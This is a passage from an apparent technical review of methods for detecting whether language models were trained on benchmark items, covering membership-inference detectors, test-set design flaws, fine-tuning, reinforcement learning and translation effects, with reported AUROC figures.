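Detecting a large change takes far fewer samples than measuring a probability precisely. In the lemons example, exposure raised the probability of "47" from 0.02 to 0.3. Suppose the tester draws ten samples and flags the item if "47" comes up at least twice. This rule catches the exposed model 85% of the time and wrongly flags the clean one 1.6% of the time. But if exposure had raised the probability only from 0.02 to 0.025, the tester would need about 5,200 samples to detect the change 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate.

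Small changes like that add up over a long text, and the mean log-probability reflects all of them. Suppose exposure raises the probability of every token in a 100-token answer from 0.90 to 0.95. The mean log-probability rises from −0.105 to −0.051, about half the magnitude. The chance of sampling an exact copy rises from 0.003% to 0.6%, but a tester who drew 50 samples would still see no exact copies about three times in four.

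CDD avoids part of this loss by counting near-copies. If a model returned to the original wording after every deviation, about 31 of the 50 answers with exposure would be within five edits of the original, compared with 3 without exposure. In practice, one different word often changes the rest of an answer, so the number with exposure lies between 0.3 and 31. The 3 near-copies without exposure would also cause a false positive at CDD's standard threshold.

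### Recovering probabilities word by word

A tester can prevent answers from drifting by supplying the correct text up to each position and asking only for the next word. WPMIA, the word-level method of Niu and colleagues, uses this to estimate an item's log-probability from text alone:

1. Split the text into words. For each word, give the model everything before it and ask for the next word, up to 100 times.
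2. Count an exact match as 1 and a word with a similar meaning as a fraction of 1, and average the results to estimate the word's probability.
3. Take the logarithm and average over all the words.
4. Repeat this with known non-members placed before the text, and again with known members.

The score combines the three averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{after non-members}} - L_{\text{after members}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}.$$

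Partial credit for similar words in step 2 reduces the number of samples needed, because an unlikely word may never come up in 100 attempts while its synonyms do. In the standard setting, a word with a similarity of 0.8 to the original counts as 0.37 of a match. Niu and colleagues counted only exact matches for one set of maths problems, because 46 is close to 47 but is a different number.

The prefixes in step 4 serve the same purpose as in ReCaLL. If a member's average is −2.0 alone, −2.4 after non-members and −1.8 after other members, its score is −0.6/−2.0, or 0.3. A non-member's score is close to zero if its average hardly changes.

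With 100 samples per word, WPMIA's AUROC on WikiMIA averaged 0.82 to 0.85 over four open models, depending on text length. It averaged 0.71 to 0.73 on a version of MIMIR that is easier than the one in earlier sections, since plain loss reaches at least 0.72 on it. Niu and colleagues also tested three closed models on WikiMIA-25, a newer set of short passages, but took only ten samples per word to save money.

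| Model | AUROC | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Cost of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.91 | 67% | $267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 37% | $78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 22% | $241 |

These results are strong for a method that sees only text, and show that well-chosen queries can recover much of what sampling whole answers loses. But most of the detection came from the prefixes. With Pythia-6.9B and 32-word passages from WikiMIA, the estimated log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.64 for the exact loss. Adding both kinds of prefix raised the AUROC to 0.85. The number of samples also mattered, as the AUROC on the same passages averaged only 0.68 with ten samples per word.

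The results are therefore open to the same objection as ReCaLL's. WikiMIA and WikiMIA-25 both separate members from non-members by date, so recent prefixes may simply help the model predict recent passages.

An outside tester may not have suitable prefixes either. When Niu and colleagues mislabelled three of the seven texts in each prefix, the AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.49. Correctly labelled prefixes from GitHub gave 0.57, so the prefixes also have to resemble the text being tested. Artificial prefixes, written partly by the tested model, gave 0.75. For a benchmark, the tester would ideally have similar items that the model is known to have seen and others that it hasn't.

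WPMIA also needs a great many short requests. Each closed-model experiment took about 240,000 requests for 226 passages, or roughly a thousand per passage. With the same ten samples per word, a benchmark of 1,000 items of 100 words each would take 3 million requests. An interface that scores supplied text would return exact log-probabilities for the same items in 1,000 runs, or 3,000 with both prefixes.

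## How strong the signal is after real training

Access to exact token probabilities helps only if training on an item has changed them. The first OLMo 7B model trained on a collection of about 2 trillion tokens, so a 200-token benchmark item on a single web page would make up one ten-billionth of it. Training would correct the model's predictions for that item only once or twice, while the rest of the text kept changing the same weights. In the cleanest tests so far, the usual grey-box detectors can't distinguish such text from text the model never saw.

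### Text seen about once

The best-known evidence comes from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Duan, Suri and colleagues built the MIMIR test set from the training and test parts of the Pile and ran five detectors on Pythia models, using passages of at most 200 words. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Source of text | Loss | Min-K% | zlib | Neighbours | Reference model |
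|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| Scientific papers | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| Program code | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

Program code was the only kind of text on which any detector exceeded 0.6. Even the scores in the reference-model column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several reference models and kept the one that worked best. Most of the others did poorly.

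Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, found the same with a wider set of scores. Besides perplexity and Min-K%, they measured how many of a text's tokens were among the model's top guesses and how uncertain the model was at each position. For each kind of text, they compared up to 1,000 training passages with up to 1,000 test passages. With Pythia-6.9B, the average AUROC ranged from 0.490 on YouTube subtitles to 0.518 on scientific papers. With OLMo-2-7B, it ranged from 0.490 to 0.533 on mathematical code.

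On scientific papers, Pythia's perplexity averaged 7.9 for passages seen in training and 8.0 for unseen ones. The standard deviation within each group was about 3.7, more than thirty times the difference between the averages.

The strictest test is from June 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, use the order in which a model read its training data:

1. Take a model whose developers published the training data, its order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.
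2. Choose a checkpoint from before the end of the first pass through the data.
3. Draw members at random from the text the model had read by then, and non-members from the text it read afterwards.
4. Run the detectors on the model as it was at that checkpoint.

Developers shuffle the data before training, so the two groups differ only by chance.

| | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | OLMo 7B |
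|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Step 97,000 | Step 400,000 |
| End of the first pass | About step 98,500 | About step 452,000 |
| AUROC of published detectors | 0.487–0.513 | 0.490–0.521 |
| Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 0.6–2.5% | 0.9–1.9% |
| AUROC of classifiers that never query the model | 0.490–0.505 | 0.491–0.496 |

The detectors included plain loss, Min-K%, Min-K%++, zlib and ReCaLL. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013, so even the highest, 0.521 for ReCaLL on OLMo, is compatible with guessing. With only 1,000 texts in each group, the test can't rule out a very small signal.

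### Why one exposure leaves so little

One reason is the amount of training data. Duan and colleagues tested Pythia checkpoints on text from the 100 training steps before each checkpoint. The AUROC rose quickly over the first few thousand steps and then declined. They suggest that a model overfits when it has been trained on little data for its size and generalises better later. In other models, which were trained on the same text several times, detection improved steadily with the number of passes.

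Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, derived a similar relationship for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. For detectors based on how well an image matches its caption, the expected gap between members and non-members shrinks at least as fast as

$$\frac{T}{N},$$

where T is the number of passes and N the number of training examples. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the limit on the gap to a tenth. As Gomez enlarged the training set, the AUROC of one such detector fell from 0.94 to 0.51. The derivation doesn't cover language models, but Duan's results point in the same direction.

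The second reason is that unseen text usually overlaps with the training data. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's test passages also occur in its training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for program code. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUROC of plain loss on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. They don't recommend this filtering as a test, because the non-members it keeps are unusual. Benchmark questions also contain many stock phrases, so much of their wording is often in a model's training data even when the benchmark isn't.

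The detectors are also weaker than they could be. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) applied the full likelihood-ratio test to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test detected pretraining data, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Training therefore leaves some trace that the low-compute scores miss, though few outsiders would have the compute to run this test on a frontier model.

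The other way to use a weak signal is to pool many texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when texts are pooled. If AUROCs from the Pile carried over to a benchmark that had leaked completely, the sample-size formula of Shihab and colleagues implies that a test based on plain loss (0.513) would need about 2,900 items and one based on the reference model (0.558) about 145. Both figures assume that the tester knows the exact average score of clean items. The errors that Zarzecki and colleagues found in benchmark-level tests show that this is hard to achieve.

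All these results concern text that a model was trained on about once, usually from deduplicated collections. A popular benchmark may have dozens of copies online in slightly different formats, and some of them survive deduplication, so near-chance results on the Pile don't show that a much-copied benchmark is undetectable. Given those results, though, a detector's failure to flag an obscure item is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

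### Why earlier results looked better

Many of the AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.9 in earlier sections come from test sets split by date. Duan and colleagues measured the effect of such a split. They used the same Pythia models and still took members from the Pile's Wikipedia articles, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards.

| Detector, Pythia-12B | AUROC, non-members from the Pile's test part | AUROC, newer non-members |
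|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The models had not memorised more than before. Newer articles contain names and events that no model from that period could predict well, so a detector that scores well on this test may only be distinguishing old text from new.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, took the argument further with "blind" methods, which look only at the text and don't use the model. One extracts the dates in a passage and classifies it as a member of the training data if none is later than a cutoff. Another trains a simple classifier on 80% of the labelled texts, using which words occur in each, and tests it on the rest. A third looks for rare words or phrases that are much more common among members.

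| Test set | Measure | Best published detector | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, split by date | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Scientific papers, split by date | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Papers, all earlier months against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
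| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

On WikiMIA, checking dates alone caught 52.3% of members, more than the best published detector, which was Min-K%++.

Matching the publication dates does not solve the problem. The Gutenberg test set contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its site later than the members. By then it had changed the standard text at the top of its files, and its links ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". A one-month gap can also leave traces. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file label for a conference with a March deadline.

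The blind classifiers' success doesn't prove that Min-K% relies on the same clues, because they learned from labelled examples and Min-K% doesn't. But a high score on these test sets isn't evidence that a method detects membership, because a method can get one without using the model. The drop in ReCaLL's results is consistent with this. Its average AUROC was about 0.90 on WikiMIA, but Wang and colleagues measured 0.487 to 0.498 with Pythia models on text that differed only in when the model was trained on it.

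On BookMIA, Das and colleagues also tested their word classifier only on books by authors absent from its training data. It still reached an AUROC of 0.803, which strengthens the suspicion that LOS-Net's results on books partly reflect the books' age.

A tester who compares a benchmark with newly written questions can also use a blind classifier as an easy check. If the classifier can separate the two sets from their text alone, a difference in perplexity between them may be unrelated to exposure.

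### Test designs that avoid the problem

The basic remedy is to divide the data at random before training. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile, which has an official test split, and the newer DataComp-LM collection. The DataComp-LM team drew smaller pools at random from 240 trillion tokens of web text and trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. Most of those models trained on a filtered version of their pool, so a tester has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

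Deduplication can spoil even a random split. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rare document with two copies. If both copies land in the training part, deduplication removes one, but if both land in the test part, both stay, because MIMIR's makers checked the test part only against the training part. The two parts then no longer have the same make-up. They cite a study in which a word classifier reached AUROCs of up to 0.86 on some versions of MIMIR. Deduplicating everything before splitting would avoid this problem, but nobody can do that for a model that has already been trained.

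The checkpoint design avoids this problem because the developers deduplicated and shuffled the data before training. Jiang, Liu and Koyejo propose another method in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*. They sample members and non-members uniformly from the files of a pretraining collection, remove duplicates within and between the groups, and test statistically for any remaining difference.

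Both designs need published training data, and the checkpoint design also needs the order in which the model saw it. The developers of Llama, Qwen and the leading commercial models don't publish this information, so the clean results cover only models up to 7 billion parameters. In Duan's tests with the reference comparison, detection improved slightly with size, from 0.511 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.558 for the largest, so detection may work somewhat better on larger models. But larger models also tend to be trained on more data, which makes detection harder.

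### Repeated exposure in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can leave a much stronger trace. Fu and colleagues tested BioMistral-NLU-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned for two passes on a collection of medical tasks. On one dataset about the timing of events in clinical records, perplexity over the first 200 tokens separated seen from unseen items with an AUROC of 0.994. The model's average perplexity was 1.4 on seen items and 3.0 on unseen items.

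The AUROC rose from 0.625 with only the first 50 tokens to 0.953 with the first 100. Fu and colleagues say this is because the model learned to predict only the answers, so the signal begins with the answer.

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee detection, however. On a dataset of medical transcripts in the same collection, the same model gave AUROCs between 0.474 and 0.600. For Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model fine-tuned on general conversations, AUROCs ranged from 0.522 to 0.636. The 0.994 result may also partly reflect differences between the dataset's official training and test splits.

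Fu and colleagues attribute the contrast with pretraining to the sizes of the datasets and batches (the groups of examples that share one training step). BioMistral-NLU's batches held 64 examples, while a pretraining batch holds millions of tokens, so a single item has far more influence on a fine-tuning step. Researchers who compare detectors often add their test items during fine-tuning, so their results are weak evidence of how detectable an item is when it appeared once in pretraining.

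### Changes in how a model answers

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, prefer certain kinds of answers and reason step by step. This further training can blur earlier traces of contamination, although Lau and colleagues found that a signal can survive instruction tuning. The further training particularly affects text-only detectors because it changes the style and length of the text they analyse.

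*Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how post-training affects VeilProbe, a detector that trains a classifier on numerical features derived from a text and the model's response to it. On book passages, VeilProbe's AUROC was 0.936 with the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 0.888 with the instruction-tuned version. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of training-set passages it detected fell from 68.2% to 53.6%.

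Their correction, CalibDCD, works in five steps:

1. Collect texts that the model is known not to have seen.
2. Query the model about each text in ten altered ways, for example with "Answer" or "Summary" placed before it, and record how the features and the membership score change.
3. Keep the three alterations that raise the scores of these unseen texts the most.
4. Find the directions in which the features move under all three.
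5. Shrink the features along those directions and retrain the classifier.

If z is the list of features and z_shift is its part along the shared directions, the corrected features are

$$z' = z - \lambda\, z_{\text{shift}},$$

with λ between 0.7 and 1. For features (3, 4) and a shift along the first number only, λ = 0.8 gives (0.6, 4). The method picks the λ and the number of directions that lower the scores of the unseen texts the most. A partial correction usually works better than λ = 1, since the same directions also carry some information about membership.

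Yang and colleagues tried this with two detectors, three models and four test sets. The AUROC rose in all 24 combinations, by 2.1 points on average and 7.0 at most. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of members caught rose by 7.0 percentage points on average. For VeilProbe on the book passages, the AUROC recovered from 0.888 to 0.917, and the share caught rose from 53.6% to 68.6%.

There are two reasons to discount these gains. All four test sets, including WikiMIA and BookMIA, where blind methods do so well, separate members from non-members by date. The signal that post-training blurred and the correction restored may therefore have been partly the difference between old and new writing. Yang and colleagues also tuned the correction to lower the scores of the unseen texts from step 1, then kept those texts in the final evaluation. They acknowledge that the shifts may have causes other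 than post-training, and their method does not use the base model.

### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both raise the probability of a given text. Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers works differently. The model writes several answers to a question q, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The two objectives are

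$$\text{minimise } -\ln p(\text{given text}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(o)],$$

where o is an answer that the model wrote and R(o) is its reward, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

RL makes the model's own successful reasoning more likely. It doesn't directly raise the probability of the benchmark question's wording, because the question is only the input. The published solution doesn't appear in training either, because the grading program needs only the final result. Perplexity could in principle detect the change in the model's answers, but RL also makes a model more certain about problems it hasn't trained on.

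Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, therefore test whether the model can leave its preferred line of reasoning. Their detector, Self-Critique, uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that also appears in the free-energy score:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most likely token. The tester records the entropy at each position as a list E₁.
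2. The model receives the question again together with its first answer, and the tester asks for a different line of reasoning. The entropies of the second answer form a list E₂.
3. The tester compares the two lists. A high similarity suggests that the model trained on the question.

The score is

$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\text{length of the shorter list}}{\text{length of the longer list}},$$

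where zeros fill up the shorter list before the cosine is taken. Suppose the first answer has entropies (0, 2, 0, 1). If the second has (0, 1, 0, 2, 0), the cosine is 4/5 and the length ratio is 4/5, so the score is 0.64. If the second answer repeats the pattern of the first exactly, the score is 1.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues trained models with RL on a mixture that contained half the problems from each of four sets: the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and two collections of logic puzzles. The models trained on each included problem two or three times. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets. The researchers applied the older detectors to the models' answers instead of the questions.

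| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ReCaLL | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| CDD (text only) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique is clearly better than the rest, but an AUROC of 0.70 is too low to decide whether a single problem is contaminated. The individual results are also imprecise. Each AIME set has 30 problems, 15 of them planted, so its AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.09. The puzzle sets have 100 problems each, and their AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.67 with the Qwen model have standard errors of about 0.05. Tests on other models and training algorithms gave similar AUROCs, mostly between 0.60 and 0.76.

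Detection fell to near chance when the researchers asked for an unusual approach without showing the model its first answer. Even when the model sees that answer, a problem with only one sensible solution could cause a false positive, because the model would have to solve it the same way twice even if it had never seen the problem before.

Earlier exposure in pretraining also makes contamination harder to detect. Tao and colleagues put half of the GSM8K test questions in the RL data of a small Qwen model whose pretraining data probably already included many of them. Self-Critique scored only 0.59 over all the questions. It scored 0.88 on the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth.

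Self-Critique is a grey-box method, but it needs only a few token probabilities at each position. On AIME 2025, its AUROC was 0.70 with the three most likely tokens at each position and 0.72 with the top 50. An interface that returns five alternatives per generated token would be enough. Commercial reasoning models rarely return even those while they reason, so for now the method is mainly useful on models with open weights.

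### Translated items

Dekoninck et al. and *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that rewording benchmark items or training a model further can hide the model's exposure to them from current detectors. Translation can also hide it unintentionally, since popular benchmarks are available in many languages.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions plus varying amounts of the MMLU test set in Arabic, then tested the models on MMLU in English.

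| Model | English accuracy without the Arabic test items | English accuracy with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Min-K%++ had AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.44 on the English questions, so it did not detect the exposure. This is expected because Min-K%++ scores token probabilities. Training on Arabic raises the probability of the Arabic tokens, while knowledge of the right answer can carry over to English.

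The gains may overstate what the leaked answers contributed. The comparison models were trained on no extra Arabic questions, so the exposed models also had more training on the question format. That could matter for Gemma, which initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, the effect of exposure varied by model, and Mistral's score collapsed after training on all the Arabic items.

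TS-Guessing with one answer option masked didn't give a consistent signal either. Abbas and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers to the same questions in English, Arabic and French. Training on half of the Arabic items raised the share of questions that Llama answered the same way in all three languages from 18% to 53%, and raised Qwen's share from 9% to 80%. Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy, but its agreement across languages rose only modestly.

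Abbas and colleagues compare these rates with the 6% agreement expected from random guessing, which is a poor baseline for a capable model. If a model gets 90% of the questions right in each language, and its errors are independent across languages, it would give three matching answers at least 73% of the time without any contamination. They therefore offer the measure as a diagnostic, not a test of membership.

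A tester who suspects that a model was trained on a particular translation could run a grey-box detector on that translation. The tester's copy would have to be close to the exact text in the training data, because Duan and colleagues found that small differences in wording are enough to make a training text look unseen.

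## Direct comparisons of grey-box and black-box detectors

Dekoninck and colleagues remarked that grey-box methods often perform better than black-box ones, but gave no figures for this. Their experiments, however, include one of the few tests of both kinds on the same models and items.

### Perplexity against text overlap

Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B on 25,000 examples each. Most were general instructions, and the rest were a random half of the items from four benchmarks, with each item included once or five times. The other half served as non-members, so the two groups differ only by chance.

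They knew of no text-only probe that would work on single items without leaked information such as the benchmark's name, so they made a simple one. It scores the model's answer to a question by its overlap with the benchmark's answer, based on the longest common subsequence. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Detector | Phi-2: 1 copy | Phi-2: 5 copies | GPT-2 XL: 1 copy | GPT-2 XL: 5 copies | Mistral-7B: 1 copy | Mistral-7B: 5 copies |
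|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap (text only) | 1.5% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 23.9% |
| Perplexity | 6.7% | 21.2% | 8.6% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 27.3% |
| Min-K% | 6.5% | 20.3% | 7.1% | 36.2% | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Lower-casing | 3.6% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 24.0% | 2.8% | 21.7% |
| Reference model | 2.3% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 7.5% |

When the leaked items appeared once in the training data, text overlap caught close to 1% of them, the share that guessing would catch. When they appeared five times, perplexity caught eight times as many as text overlap on GPT-2 XL, but only slightly more on Mistral. Mistral had probably learned to recite solutions, since its accuracy on the leaked GSM8K problems rose from 9% to 93%. GPT-2 XL reached only 14% on the same problems, so its answers can rarely have matched the benchmark's.

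Access to probabilities didn't always improve detection. With five copies, the reference-model score did worse than text overlap on Phi-2 and Mistral, and no better on GPT-2 XL.

Text overlap is also a weak baseline, because it uses a single answer and makes no allowance for easy questions. After training on five copies, Phi-2 answered 99.5% of the leaked ARC questions correctly, but also 66% of the others. A correct short answer overlaps fully with the benchmark's answer whether or not the question was leaked, so any threshold that catches many leaked items of this kind also flags many clean ones. The experiment therefore shows that perplexity outperforms a crude text-only score, but not how it compares with better ones.

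Neither kind of detector worked when the training data contained reworded items. Training on five reworded copies raised Phi-2's accuracy on the original questions by an average of 15 percentage points, but no detector caught more than 1.6% of them.

### Perplexity against CDD

Sela tested CDD, a more elaborate text-only probe that looks for near-identical answers among 50 samples, on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For GSM8K and MATH, Sela planted 100 items in the fine-tuning data and kept 100 others as non-members. For HumanEval, Sela used 32 of each. Training usually ran for three passes, so even a single copy appeared three times in training.

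The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the largest model, where guessing gives 50%. The adapters are LoRA adapters.

| What training changed | CDD: 1 copy | CDD: 5 copies | CDD: 10 copies | Perplexity: 1 copy | Perplexity: 5 copies | Perplexity: 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter (0.8 million weights) | 50% | 50% | 51% | 58% | 63% | 78% |
| Large adapter (25 million weights) | 50% | 59% | 92% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
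| All 405 million weights | 50% | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all three benchmarks, CDD exceeded 55% accuracy in 7 of the 27 combinations of benchmark, training method and number of copies, while perplexity did so in 26 and Min-K% in 25.

CDD works only if the model's sampled answers become much less varied. With the small adapter and ten copies, the training loss fell from 2.35 to 1.26, so the model had learned something, but its sampled answers still differed from one another. CDD's accuracy rose sharply only in runs where the loss fell below about 0.5. Perplexity doesn't require this loss of variety, because it falls with a modest rise in the probability of the right tokens, even if the model still usually writes something else.

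One GSM8K problem illustrates collapse. Roger buys a house for $100,000, pays 20% down, and his parents pay 30% of the rest, so he still owes $56,000. The model produced different wrong solutions with the small adapter but followed the benchmark's solution almost word for word with the large one. One sample with the large adapter put the down payment at $200 instead of $20,000 and still arrived at $56,000, which suggests that the model was reciting the answer rather than calculating it.

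Sela attributes the collapse mainly to the number of weights that training can change, but the size of the underlying model evidently matters too. Training all 162 million weights of the middle-sized model on ten copies left CDD at chance on GSM8K, while training an adapter with 25 million weights was enough for CDD to beat chance on the largest model.

The count of 26 against 7 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Sela chose each detector's threshold on the same items used to measure its accuracy. After such tuning, a random score would average about 54% accuracy with 100 items in each group, and about 57% with HumanEval's 32. CDD gains less from tuning because most of its scores are exactly zero. A stricter limit is the accuracy a random score would reach less than 5% of the time, which is 59% for the larger sets and 66% for HumanEval. Perplexity still passes this limit in 21 of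 the 27 combinations. Perplexity also does better on AUROC, which involves no threshold. With ten copies of each GSM8K problem and the small adapter, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.50 for CDD.

The training method also made contamination easier to detect from perplexity, because the models trained on questions and answers together and Sela measured perplexity on the questions. Training on the answers alone would have left a much weaker signal in the questions' perplexity.

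The biggest limitation is the size of the models tested. The paper that introduced CDD reported relative improvements of 21% to 30% over other detectors on models with about 7 billion parameters, and Sela warns against applying the new results to models of that size. Larger models memorise more readily, so CDD may do better on them, but it may also raise more false alarms on questions they can solve without having seen them before.

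### Counting changed predictions

The best evidence for text-only detection comes from Lau and colleagues, who turned the idea behind CoDeC into a test that needs no probabilities. CoDeC measures whether other items from a dataset make an item easier to predict. Lau and colleagues check only whether the model's top choice for the next token changes:

1. For each document, find the three most similar documents in the same dataset.
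2. Find places where the preceding words also occur in those three documents, and choose up to 16, starting with the longest matches.
3. At each place, give the model the real text up to that point and check whether its next token is right.
4. Repeat this with the three similar documents in front.
5. Count how often the extra text turned a wrong prediction into a right one (helped) and a right one into a wrong one (hurt).

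The score is the share of changes that hurt:

$$S = \frac{\text{number hurt}}{\text{number helped} + \text{number hurt}}.$$

In a patent from the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, the extra text hurt 11 predictions and helped 2, so S is 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it hurt 1 and helped 10, so S is 0.09. Only about a tenth of positions change. Choosing positions with matching text gives the same accuracy as spreading the requests evenly, with about a third as many.

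Lau and colleagues ran two comparisons. In the pretraining test, they used 11 base models with public training data. The members were parts of that data, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and the non-members were later news, patents, benchmarks and other datasets. In the randomised test, they took 16 datasets newer than the Pile, randomly split them into members and non-members, and fine-tuned 14 models for one pass on the members. They did this for four different splits. The table gives the AUROC separately for single documents and whole datasets.

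| Detector | Pretraining: datasets | Pretraining: documents | Randomised: datasets | Randomised: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.849 | 0.808 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.879 | 0.835 |
| zlib | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.555 |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.856 | 0.951 | 0.770 |
| Changed predictions (text only) | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.858 | 0.706 |
| SaMIA (text only) | 0.562 | 0.547 | 0.835 | 0.738 |
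| Share of first 32 tokens predicted correctly (text only) | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.935 | 0.787 |

SaMIA asks for several continuations of a text's opening and measures their average overlap with the real one.

In the pretraining test, counting changed predictions was almost as good as CoDeC for whole datasets and far better than loss or Min-K%. With thresholds set on the other models, it caught 116 of 129 training datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 others. CoDeC caught 110 and also wrongly flagged 9.

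But the members and non-members in this test were different kinds of text from different periods. Six of the nine false positives were the 2025 patents, and most of the misses were the Pile's scientific papers. The Pile also contains patents, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with a type of document. A classifier that saw only the texts separated the two groups of datasets with an AUROC of 0.718. Shihab and colleagues treat such a result as grounds for rejecting a test. Six of their comparisons failed this check, with text-only AUROCs of about 0.95, because members and non-members came from different collections. Where both came from the same collection, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.54.

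The score responds to a model's exposure to a benchmark, not only to differences between texts, at least after four passes of fine-tuning on a small model. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M on GSM8K, on the programming benchmark MBPP, on both or on neither. A classifier can tell the two benchmarks apart perfectly from their text, yet the benchmarks' scores were nearly equal when the model had trained on both or neither. When it had trained on only one, that benchmark scored above 0.5 and the other about 0.07.

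The randomised test is fairer, and it changes how the detectors rank. CoDeC is clearly the best for whole datasets, Min-K% moves ahead of counting changed predictions, and zlib falls almost to chance. For single documents, loss, Min-K% and CoDeC all do better than counting changed predictions.

The last row of the table shows a score that counts how many of a document's first 32 tokens the model predicts correctly when asked for each one. This takes the same number of requests per document as counting changed predictions. Surprisingly, this simple text-only score beat both loss and Min-K% for whole datasets. Lau and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a few datasets makes a model fit them unusually well, which favours any measure of fit. In the pretraining test, the same score reached only 0.674.

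### The trial on commercial interfaces

Lau and colleagues also tried their method on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They used ten older datasets, with AIME 2026 problems and Reddit posts from 2026 as controls. The trial cost at most $133 and produced no clear evidence of contamination for any of the five models.

The two Claude models mostly didn't continue the text. Without the extra documents, about 93% of their replies were in an assistant's voice, and they gave the real next token at only about 1% of positions. The scores therefore mostly measured when the models stopped behaving like assistants. Opus's perfect score of 1.00 on MATH-500 came from three changed predictions in a single document.

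For the other three models, datasets that were very probably in the training data scored close to the controls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.58 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 on the controls. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia, below both of its controls. On MMLU, none of the five models scored above its controls.

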